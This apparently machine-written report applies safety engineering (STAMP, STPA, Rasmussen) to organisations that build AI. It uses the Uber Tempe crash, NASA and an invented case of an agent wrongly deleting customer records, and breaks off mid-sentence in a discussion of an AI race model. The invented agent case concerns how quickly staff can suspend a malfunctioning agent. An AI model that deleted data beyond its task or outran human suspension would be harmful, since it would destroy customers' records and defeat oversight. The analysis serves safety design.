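# Incentives, authority, safety culture and communication as hazards in AI

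## How an organisation can be a hazard

Organisational hazards are conditions inside a company or public body that make accidents likely, such as pay that rewards speed over care, an unfilled safety job, an unenforced rule, or a warning that never reaches the person who could act on it. Investigators have long looked for such conditions in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Organisations that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) can have them too, and some AI accidents are hard to explain without them.

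An organisation's decisions can help cause an accident even when a part failed or a person made a mistake. After most accidents someone can point to a cracked valve or a distracted driver, and often they are right. But somebody also bought the valve and scheduled its next inspection, and somebody decided how many people to put in the vehicle and whether anyone would check on them. If those decisions don't change, a new valve or driver will work under the same conditions. The organisation was also a cause if a different decision higher up would probably have prevented the harm, even with the same part or person. That does not excuse the driver, since an accident can have several causes.

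### The basic terms

A *loss* is an outcome that is unacceptable to the people responsible for a system or affected by it. Losses include more than death and injury. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of them fell into debt and had to sell their homes.

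A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. Dobbe takes this definition from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering. It is useful because it separates what designers control from what they do not. For example, a car company does not decide when a pedestrian will step into the road, but it does decide whether its car can brake when one does. The inability to brake is therefore the hazard, and the pedestrian is the outside condition.

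A *sociotechnical system* is a technology together with the people, rules, companies and regulators that build, run and oversee it. Because the system includes all of these, a hazard can lie in a staffing rota as well as in a circuit board.

One lesson Dobbe draws from Leveson is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety. A component is reliable if it consistently meets its specification, whereas safety is a property of the whole system. His example is predictive policing. Suppose a model forecasts crime and passes every fairness test its builders set. Officers act on the forecasts within the discretion their job allows, and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police too heavily. The arrest records then become training data for the next version of the model. The discrimination persists or grows even though every component has worked as specified.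 An unreliable system can also be safe, as when a prototype that fails ten times a day runs on a closed track with an engineer ready to switch it off.

Four features of an organisation matter most in this report. *Incentives* are what the organisation rewards and punishes, and they create a hazard when people are worse off for making the careful choice than the risky one. *Authority* is the power to make decisions and stop work. It creates a hazard when people who see a danger cannot stop the work, or when nobody is sure who can. *Safety culture* is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats risk, especially when safety takes time or money. It creates a hazard when staff learn that the written rules are optional. *Communication* creates a hazard when decision-makers lack information that others in the organisation already have.

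Incentives, authority, safety culture and communication overlap as hazards. At a 2024 workshop (proceedings published as the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for accident-free records can lead them to stop reporting accidents, so that an incentive causes a failure of communication. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had little power in their team, and so gave up analytic practices they thought important. These are experts' illustrations, and nobody at the workshop estimated how often such things happen. One fatal accident shows all four hazards in much more detail.

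### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and software. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and does not assign legal blame.

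Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data and from a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown, static object |
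| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The label becomes "bicycle", still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The label returns to "other"; the object is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | "Bicycle" again, now fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| About 1 | | The operator looks up |
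| 0.2 | 40.5 | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it could not work out that she was crossing. The design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. A different part of Uber, however, was preparing operators for such pedestrians with a training course that used motorised dummies to stand in for them. Operators also told investigators that they met such pedestrians on test drives.

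Uber's engineers deliberately delayed emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as any situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or for a very abrupt onset of braking. In an emergency, the software withheld the brakes for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the permitted limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, because the design did not allow hard braking only to make a collision less severe. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. It was a prototype with known limits, and in the last 1.2 seconds it responded as its designers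 had intended.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before reaching it. Uber had resolved the technical conflict by the time it resumed road tests nine months after the crash. It had changed its radar frequency and agreed a priority rule with Volvo, and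 it left the factory braking on.

With both automatic defences held back, safety depended on the operator. Until the autumn of 2017 Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then merged the jobs. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the logging simple enough for one person, and that the change let it increase the number of test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators. The second person had served as an extra lookout and, the NTSB observed, as a reminder to the driver of her duties.

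On the night of the crash the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The operator had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, and the NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the decline in attention among people who monitor a machine that seldom fails. Research in cockpits, control rooms and ships consistently finds the same effect, which implies that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

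Uber had the means to catch operators using their phones, because every car had a camera pointed at the operator. But supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

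The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no manager whose sole task was safety and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, held the safety role as an additional duty, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars running and for deciding when they should not run.

On 13 March, five days before the crash, a testing-operations manager, Robbie Miller, emailed a warning to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, and to six other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", and blamed both the technology and the operators' conduct. According to the passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety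 issues before fatal crash* (2018), a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car.

Miller's rate of damage is hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In most of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The records cover only cars in autonomous mode, which may explain some of the difference. Five days is also little time to reverse a staffing policy, but it is enough to stop road tests, which Uber halted at all its sites the day after the crash.

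No regulator checked Uber's safety precautions. An Arizona executive order of 2015 required only that testers have someone, inside the car or elsewhere, who could direct it if necessary. A second order, issued on 1 March 2018, required a written statement from companies that tested with nobody in the car, but Uber filed nothing because it always had an operator on board. California, by contrast, required companies to apply for a permit, train their operators and test under controlled conditions first. The NTSB considered Arizona's approach deficient but noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether stricter state rules reduce harm.

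The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate defences against automation complacency, and called all three "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's weak oversight. In a separate finding, the NTSB said Uber's safety culture created conditions that contributed to the operator's long distraction.

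Members of the Board differed in how much they emphasised the company and the operator. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019). He also described the collision as "the last link in a long chain" of the company's actions and decisions (Engadget, *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality*, 2019). The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the findings and also criticised Uber, but stressed that the operator knew the rule about phones and that everyone bears some responsibility for their own safety.

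Sumwalt's reading seems the better one, although some of its claims have stronger evidence than others. Simulations and track tests support the claim about the brakes, and a study of sight lines supports the claim about attention. There is no comparable test for a safety culture. The NTSB inferred Uber's from unfilled posts, unwatched footage and neglected rules, including a drug-testing policy that Uber failed to follow even after this death. The inference is reasonable, but "culture" covers many separate decisions, and the case against Uber is strongest when it is based on specific ones, such as removing the second operator.

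### From test cars to general-purpose AI

Uber's software did one job on routes mapped in advance. A *frontier developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can run these models as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents were central to several incidents at AI companies in 2026. Much of agents' work is *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own models for its own work, often before public release. A person who supervises an agent has a task much like that of the operator in Tempe, but the agent may take a great many actions between two glances. In internal deployment, the company that builds the system also operates it and may be the only one able to monitor it.

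There are five competing views of why organisations let such things go wrong. The *systems view*, which Leveson set out in her accident model STAMP and the related method STPA, traces accidents to limits that nobody enforced and feedback that nobody received, such as the unwatched footage in Tempe. Holders of the *competition view* would look first at Uber's wish for more cars on the road and argue that rivalry makes unsafe decisions attractive even to people who know better. Holders of the *safety-culture view* would point to the neglected rules and what happened to Miller's email. The more pessimistic *complex-systems view* is that where enough parts interact closely, some accidents will happen however well people manage them. Many frontier developers defend a *learning-through-release view*, which holds that careful, staged and monitored use in the real world exposes dangers that no laboratory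 test would find.

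## Accidents as failures of constraint and feedback

Leveson explains an accident as a failure to enforce a *safety constraint*, a limit that had to hold. Such a constraint can apply to a machine (train doors must reopen if they close on a passenger) or to a company (nobody may release a product before its safety tests are complete). In her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), enforcement is a matter of control. An investigator who uses STAMP identifies the violated constraint, finds out who or what should have enforced it, and works out why they could not.

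Older methods mostly look for a chain of failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for engineers, give the example of a tank that explodes. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, and eventually the operating pressure bursts the tank and injures someone nearby. An engineer can break the chain at any link, for instance with thicker metal or a barrier round the tank. Leveson and Thomas accept that this approach worked well enough for the electromechanical systems of the past, but they object that it misses accidents in which every part meets its requirements.

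One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that had to fire its engines to slow its descent and shut them off as soon as it landed. Sensors on the legs were meant to signal the landing to the software, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded on the way down. This behaviour was known, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as specified. In STAMP's terms, the broken constraint was that the engines must run until the spacecraft reaches the surface, and nothing in the design enforced it against a false signal.

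### The four things a controller needs

A *controller* is any person, body or machine that gives commands to something and learns from its response. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a board of directors. Dobbe, following Leveson, lists four things that a controller needs:

- a goal, including the safety constraints it must enforce
- the power to change the state of what it controls
- feedback about that state
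- an accurate model of what it controls, which for a person means beliefs about how the thing works and what it is doing now.

The lander's software had a sensible goal and full control of the engines. But misleading feedback gave it a wrong model of the lander's state, so it issued a command that would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground.

Organisations can go wrong in the same ways. Bad incentives damage the goal. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a screensaver that NASA issued to its space shuttle employees before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which counted down to the launch of a section of the International Space Station. Managers said that safety came first, but the screensaver emphasised the schedule. Employees in that position can be very reliable at meeting the schedule and make an accident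 more likely as a result.

Unclear authority makes it harder to act on a danger. If two people are both authorized to deal with it, each may assume the other already has, or they may give conflicting commands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson cite Jacques Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers share a process or where the areas they control meet.

Feedback fails when reports of problems don't reach the people in charge. In Walkerton, a town in Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had earlier got rid of a government laboratory that tested water. Private companies took over the testing, but no rule required them to tell the relevant ministries when they found bacteria. The minister of health received no reports of a problem and believed the water was better than it was. Uber had a milder form of this fault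 in Tempe, where cameras recorded operators on their phones but supervisors seldom watched the footage. In both cases the people in charge took the lack of reports to mean that there was no problem, so they had a false model of the system.

A model can also be wrong even when feedback has arrived. Before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA had data from earlier flights on damage to the O-rings, the seals in the joints of its booster rockets, and engineers had raised concerns about how the seals behaved in cold weather. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, counts both as feedback that managers mishandled. She also describes missing information. Engineers had long known that the second O-ring was not a true backup for the first, but nobody entered this in the database at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the people who decided to launch did not know it. A better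 database would have supplied that fact, but it would have done little about the warnings that managers had already heard and discounted, which is the kind of failure a poor safety culture produces.

Dobbe applies the list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The risk classification system had power because its results informed officials' decisions. But its inputs were illegitimate, its designers had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and no safeguard limited the harm. He argues that if the designers had included families' finances and health in their model, they would have seen the need for a proper way to contest a verdict. Nobody can test that claim now, and it has the benefit of hindsight, but the designers would not have needed much foresight to ask what happens to a wrongly accused family.

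### Why the model alone is not enough

Much technical research on AI safety concentrates on the model itself, meaning its training data, objective and outputs. Dobbe argues that this work alone cannot make an AI system safe. Training lowers the probability of a harmful output but does not rule one out. Engineers should therefore expect the model to fail at times and pay more attention to what happens next. Some constraints have to be enforced outside the model, by software that restricts what it can do, by an operator who can step in, or by a rule about where a company may use the system.

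He also borrows Leveson's observation that most serious software accidents come from flawed requirements, and few from coding errors. The programmers wrote what someone had asked for, but the request was wrong or incomplete. Requirements are especially hard to write for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, because they have so many uses that it is hard to list everything they must never do. The point matters more now than when Dobbe made it in January 2022, because companies now routinely give these models the means to delete files or run programs.

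Dobbe concedes that the same flexibility makes it hard to form an accurate model of an AI system. This seems a serious problem for a theory in which controllers need accurate models. A pilot can learn an autopilot's modes from a manual, but nobody can write a comparable manual for a general-purpose agent, so the person who supervises one will always be partly wrong about it.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson remark that a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way the ship might sink. Similarly, a company does not have to know why an agent might misbehave to be able to stop it. But lifeboats are only useful if the crew can launch them in time, and whether a company can stop an agent in time depends on its staff and rules as much as on its software.

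### STPA, worked through an invented case

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method, based on STAMP, for finding hazards before an accident. It has four steps. The company, its agent and all the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a company stores records for small businesses and uses an agent to merge duplicates. Each record the agent deletes stays in a holding area for 60 minutes before the system permanently erases it. Suspending the agent also freezes the holding area, so engineers can restore whatever is still there. One night the agent starts deleting records that are not duplicates.

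The first step is to identify the losses and hazards. The loss is that customers permanently lose records they need. The hazard is that the live database is missing records that customers still need. The outside condition might be that a customer has kept no copy. Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard should describe the whole system, so "the agent's software is faulty" would not qualify. Faulty software is one possible cause of the hazard, and an analyst who writes it down at this stage may overlook the others.

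The analyst writes a safety constraint by stating the opposite of the hazard. In this case, the live database must contain every record that customers still need. If records go missing anyway, another constraint requires the company to suspend the agent less than 60 minutes after the first wrong deletion.

**Step 2: the control structure.** The analyst now draws the chain of controllers. Commands run down it and feedback runs up.

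| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the executives' goals and pay | A quarterly report on releases and incidents |
| Executives | Set release dates; approve or refuse a suspension of the agent | Incident reports from the safety team |
| Safety team | Tells engineers to restrict or suspend the agent | Messages from engineers |
| Engineers | Start, suspend and restart the agent | Automatic alerts and activity logs |
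| Agent | Merges and deletes records | Confirmation that each command has run |

Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a fault. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the feedback to choose a safe command, and feedback that reaches people who can do nothing about it. This company has both. The engineers see the deletions but are not allowed to suspend the agent by themselves. The executives, who can approve a suspension, see only what the safety team sends them. The board's quarterly report is useless in an emergency that lasts an hour, so the board can help prevent this loss only beforehand, through the goals and pay it sets.

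**Step 3 is to identify unsafe control actions.** An *unsafe control action* is a command that creates a hazard by being given, not given, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. The analyst checks each command in the structure for all four. For the command "suspend the agent", the analyst might find the following.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The engineers do not suspend the agent while it is deleting records that customers need |
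| Given | The engineers suspend the agent in the middle of a merge, after it has deleted two versions of a record and before it has saved the combined one |
| Mistimed | The engineers suspend the agent 90 minutes after the first wrong deletion |
| Too long or too short | The engineers lift the suspension before anyone has found the cause |

Each entry names a context, because the same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. An analyst cannot remove an entry just because a safeguard would catch the problem, since the safeguard might fail too. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them. Even if that is right, the analyst still has to think of the contexts and can miss some.

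In step 4, the analyst identifies *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, obeyed an unsafe command from a higher-level controller, or acted on a false belief. The analyst also looks for cases in which the controller gave the right command but it did not have the intended effect, for instance because an engineer suspended one copy of the agent while another kept working.

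Release pressure could produce the following scenario.

*Unsafe control action:* The executives order the engineers to restart the agent before anyone knows why it deleted the records.

In this loss scenario, the company has promised to release a product based on the agent on Friday, and the executives' bonuses depend on the date. On Tuesday an engineer suspends the agent in time to restore the records it deleted. By Thursday there have been no more wrong deletions, and the executives take this as a sign that the fault has gone, although a suspended agent could not have deleted anything. The safety team reports that the cause is still unknown. The executives reply that nobody has shown the agent to be dangerous, and order a restart. That night the agent deletes more records, and the system permanently erases them before anyone notices.

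The bonus gave the executives a reason to accept poor evidence, though it did not force them to restart the agent. Their faulty goal thus led to a faulty understanding of the system. A new constraint could bar anyone from restarting the agent until the safety team has confirmed the cause in writing. The analyst should also examine the board's decision about bonuses, which was itself a control action, taken months earlier by people who may never have heard of the agent.

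The scenario for unclear authority needs no greed or haste.

*Unsafe control action:* The engineer on call does not suspend the agent while it is deleting records that customers need.

In one loss scenario, company policy makes the safety team responsible for incidents involving agents, and the operations manual requires engineers to keep the agent running unless instructed to stop it. The agent starts deleting data at 2.00 a.m. At 2.10 the engineer sees an alert and messages the safety officer on duty. The officer assumes the engineer has already suspended the agent and starts to study the logs, while the engineer waits for an instruction. At 3.00 the agent begins to erase the records.

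Both of them wanted to save the records, but each was wrong about what the other would do. A rule in the manual that the engineer on call must suspend the agent would probably have helped. More monitoring would not have, because both already knew about the deletions.

### The delay condition

The company could lose the records even if nobody misunderstood anything. To prevent a harm, people have to detect the problem, pass it to someone with authority, reach a decision and carry it out, and all of this has to take less time than the harm does:

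detection + escalation + decision + action < time until the harm

Suppose that the company's monitoring takes 10 minutes to raise an alert. The engineer then needs 45 minutes to reach the executives through the safety team, the executives take 120 minutes to decide, and the engineer takes 5 minutes to suspend the agent. The whole process takes 180 minutes, but the system starts to erase records after 60, so the suspension comes two hours too late even though everyone has followed the rules.

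Faster detection would not be enough, because even with an instant alert the process would still take 170 minutes. An instant decision by the executives would not be enough either, because the other three stages take exactly 60 minutes, and the first record is gone by then. If the engineer on call may suspend the agent without asking, however, only detection and action remain, and together they take 15 minutes. That figure assumes the engineer decides immediately, but the engineer could take 40 minutes to decide and still finish with five minutes to spare.

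Since STPA looks at the worst case, a company should estimate how long it would take to stop an agent at 3 a.m. on a holiday weekend, when the relevant executive is asleep or on a plane. If it uses its average times, it will conclude that it can stop an agent in time, even though it would be too slow on some nights.

Junior staff already have this power on aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson consider this clearly necessary because there is no time to go up the chain of command. They point out that the sailor may not make any other decisions about the landing. An AI company could copy that by letting any engineer suspend an agent and reserving the decision to restart it for someone else.

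Local authority has drawbacks too. Leveson and Thomas warn that when several people can stop an operation, each may leave it to the others. Separate decisions that look sensible can also be dangerous in combination. Dulac, Marais and Leveson give the example of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where the people who planned the vessel, harbour, cargo and timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another. In the invented company, a quick suspension in the middle of a merge could destroy a record. Before the company could safely tell engineers to act on a suspicion, it would have to fix that, perhaps by making the agent save each combined record before deleting the originals.

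The company could also keep deleted records for four hours instead of one, so that even the slow process would finish with an hour to spare. This applies a design principle that Dobbe takes from Leveson, that operators should be able to see and reverse an error before it does unacceptable damage. Keeping records longer may well be cheaper than reorganising the chain of command.

A real company often will not know how long it has to stop a harm, whereas the invented company knows because it chose the holding time. Some harms take only seconds, and no arrangement of people can meet the condition that quickly. For those harms, the limit has to be automatic, or the company has to deny the agent the power to do them.

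### An analysis of NASA's technical authority

Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have applied the same approach to an organisation. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority to improve its decisions about safety. The authority's senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, had their own budgets and managers, which protected them from the shuttle programme's pressure to save money and keep to schedule. NASA asked the group to help plan an assessment of the authority, and in particular to find measures that would show whether it was working. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) reports the results.

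An analysis of safety at NASA defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. It derived constraints from this definition, for example that highly qualified experts must make technical decisions about safety, and that staff must have a way to raise technical concerns and get them resolved. It then mapped NASA's control structure and traced each constraint to the offices that had to enforce it. Some responsibilities belonged to nobody, and others to several offices that might come into conflict.

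Next the researchers considered four ways the authority could fail. It might approve something unsafe. It might block something safe, which would delay NASA's work and reduce support for the authority. It might take too long to decide, or it might make a good decision that had too little effect on what engineers built and flew. The researchers applied these four failures to every part of the organisation that had a role in safety decisions and listed 250 risks, most of which they thought important.

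To find out which risks to watch, they built a computer simulation from nine connected models of factors such as staffing, launch rate and the ageing of the shuttles. They ran it 200 times, randomly varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent either way. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though its effectiveness slowly declined as success made people complacent. In the other runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then collapsed.

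The collapses came from combinations of weaknesses, such as shortages of staff, resources and support. Past a certain point the authority's decline reinforced itself, and serious incidents and accidents became frequent. A backlog of investigations could make matters worse, because overloaded engineers might investigate less thoroughly and propose less effective remedies. The accidents led the simulated NASA to put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to contribute much. Its staff, overwhelmed with problems, began to issue large numbers of waivers, permissions to fly with a problem unresolved.

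In the simulation, waivers were a late warning sign because they rose sharply only when risk was already climbing fast. The number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier signal. The authority's ability to recruit NASA's best engineers might also do so, because employees notice which jobs carry prestige. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged that these indicators still needed testing at NASA.

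They also found a gap in the authority's independence. The warrant holders relied on engineers called trusted agents, who worked for both the authority and the shuttle projects and had no protection from the projects' budgets and deadlines. The warrant holders could therefore be formally independent and still base their decisions on information from engineers exposed to those pressures.

The simulation deserves some caution. "More than three-quarters" describes how a model behaved, not the authority's real chance of success. The researchers chose the equations and the range of variation based on NASA's written plan and their own experience of the agency. They did not compare the results with the authority's later record, and the authority's own programme paid for part of the work. The finding about trusted agents is more secure because it does not depend on the simulation, and anyone could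 confirm it by checking whom those engineers worked for. An AI company could run the same check on a safety team that relies on the engineers building the product for its test results.

### Can a control diagram represent power?

A sceptic might object that a diagram of formal authority can miss informal power. An executive can make it known that bad news is unwelcome. A manager may have the formal power to stop a launch but know that using it would end her career. An investor who doesn't appear on the diagram may have more influence than the board. The analysis also depends on who defines the losses. Leveson and Thomas write that managers, regulators or customers may do so, and an analysis that managers commission may leave out harm to people whom the company has no reason to care about.

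Leveson and her collaborators would reply that they use "control" more broadly than the military does, to include the influence of shared values, company policy and self-interest as well as orders. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure "does not assume obedience", and that one purpose of STPA is to anticipate what happens when people do something else. On this account, a competent analyst will include the executive who discourages bad news and the manager who fears for her career among the loss scenarios.

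Their studies of NASA support this. Dulac, Marais and Leveson describe members of Congress who wanted jobs for their own states, a budget office that made NASA justify its existence, and contractors who hesitated to bring bad news to a valuable customer. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (2005), Leveson, Barrett and colleagues argue that the protections NASA introduced after Challenger slowly decayed, until the same pressures contributed to the loss of Columbia. They conclude that structural changes are unlikely to last if the organisation's values and surroundings stay the same. They also warn against assuming a large organisation has a single culture, because each centre, project and profession at NASA has its own.

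Dobbe concedes more to the sceptic, accepting that these methods will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships" because somebody has to decide what goes into the model. He does not think this is necessarily bad, but he wants analysts to be open about it and to give vulnerable people a say in the design.

This is a good answer to the objection that STAMP has no place for politics, but a weaker answer to the more practical worry that STPA can identify a constraint the company needs without giving the analyst any power to impose it. An analyst at the invented company could correctly report that the executives' bonuses make a premature restart likely, but the report would go to those same executives.

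## Competition as the cause of unsafe decisions

Suppose the executives of the invented company accept the analyst's whole report. They scrap the bonuses, forbid any restart until the safety team has found the cause, and postpone the product by a month. On Friday a rival releases a similar agent. The rival wins the customers, hires two of the best engineers and uses its sales to raise money. By the next quarter, the first company has less to spend on safety because its executives had good values and followed a good procedure, and its board wants to know why the product was late.

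The main claim of the competition view is that companies can make unsafe decisions even if nobody in them is greedy or careless. Everyone in an industry may prefer that all companies test their products for an extra month. But each company gains by testing for slightly less time than its rivals, and a company that refuses to do so loses business to the others. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Competition also moves money, staff and influence from companies with wide safety margins to companies with narrow ones, so an industry can end up with narrow margins even if most of its managers started out cautious. If this view is right, reforming one company mostly changes which company takes the risk.

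### How everyday savings use up a safety margin

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how competitive pressure affects daily work. Rasmussen, who had studied industrial accidents for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, had come to distrust explanations that stop at somebody's error. He pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, the staff cannot cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and the work is unsafe if it crosses the third.

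Managers ask for lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways of working to avoid overload. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of what is safe. People also constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, because no instruction covers every local circumstance. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movements of molecules in a gas. On average they drift in the direction of the pressure, so a workplace can approach the limit of what is safe without anyone deciding to.

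He considers stricter instructions a poor remedy because people almost never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants who want to strike can do so by working exactly according to the rules. For the same reason, an investigator can easily find someone after an accident who broke a rule by doing what everyone did.

Hazardous systems usually have several defences, which makes it hard to see how close they are to an accident. Suppose a chemical plant has two safety valves, each maintained by a different crew. If one crew stops testing its valve, the plant runs as before, and the crew concludes that the test was a waste of time. The other crew may reach the same conclusion about its own valve. How close each crew is to an accident now depends on what the other has done, and neither knows what that is. Rasmussen expects defences to decay in this way whenever pressure on costs dominates. Eventually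 a normal variation in one person's behaviour is enough to cause an accident. If that person had acted differently, something else would very likely have caused one later.

He found this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. A shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ship, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and too many passengers came aboard, all of which made the ship less stable. Operations managers had moved the ship to a port with a different berth, so the crew had to change how they docked, under time pressure. The people in each department were only trying to save money or time.

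Uber's test programme looks similar. The company held back the emergency brakes, removed the second operator and did not watch the footage, and each of these decisions was tolerable only if the other safeguards worked.

Rasmussen's model also explains why people who blame competition for unsafe decisions expect little from safety campaigns. A campaign pushes work back from the unsafe edge, but the pressure to cut cost and effort continues, so the effect lasts only as long as the campaign. Rasmussen therefore wrote that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end". Wider safety margins can disappear too, as when drivers adapt to better brakes. He preferred to show people where the edge is and let them practise working near it. He thought this might even be safer than a large margin that shrinks unpredictably.

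Competition can also weaken outside checks. Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry, based on tanker and ferry accidents, shows insurers and national authorities losing influence in the depressed market of the 1980s. Shipowners gained influence over the classification societies, which certify ships, and neither the owners nor the societies kept legislators properly informed. A careful shipowner in that market could not count on a regulator to hold competitors to the same standard.

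The model is more descriptive than quantitative. Rasmussen gave no general way to tell how strong the pressure is or how far a workplace is from the edge of safe operation, and he admitted that finding safe limits for loosely structured work was still a research problem. His examples are also workplaces where the drift ended in disaster, since those that drifted and then corrected themselves do not produce court reports.

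He lists Chernobyl among accidents that came from pressure for cost-effectiveness in "an aggressive, competitive environment", but a Soviet power station had no commercial rivals. NASA's shuttle had none either, yet a NASA screensaver counted down to the next launch. A state plan or a politician can evidently create the same pressure as a market, so the competition view is more plausible as the narrower claim that rivalry is a strong source of pressure that a company cannot remove by itself.

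### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of the rivalry itself. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost a team part of its advantage.
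- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, for "enmity", is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let D be the leader's lead. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − D. The runner-up therefore compares two options. By overtaking, it gets an AI that works with a probability of just under s − D, which is also what this option is worth to it. By staying behind, it gets the leader's AI, which works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e. Overtaking pays only if

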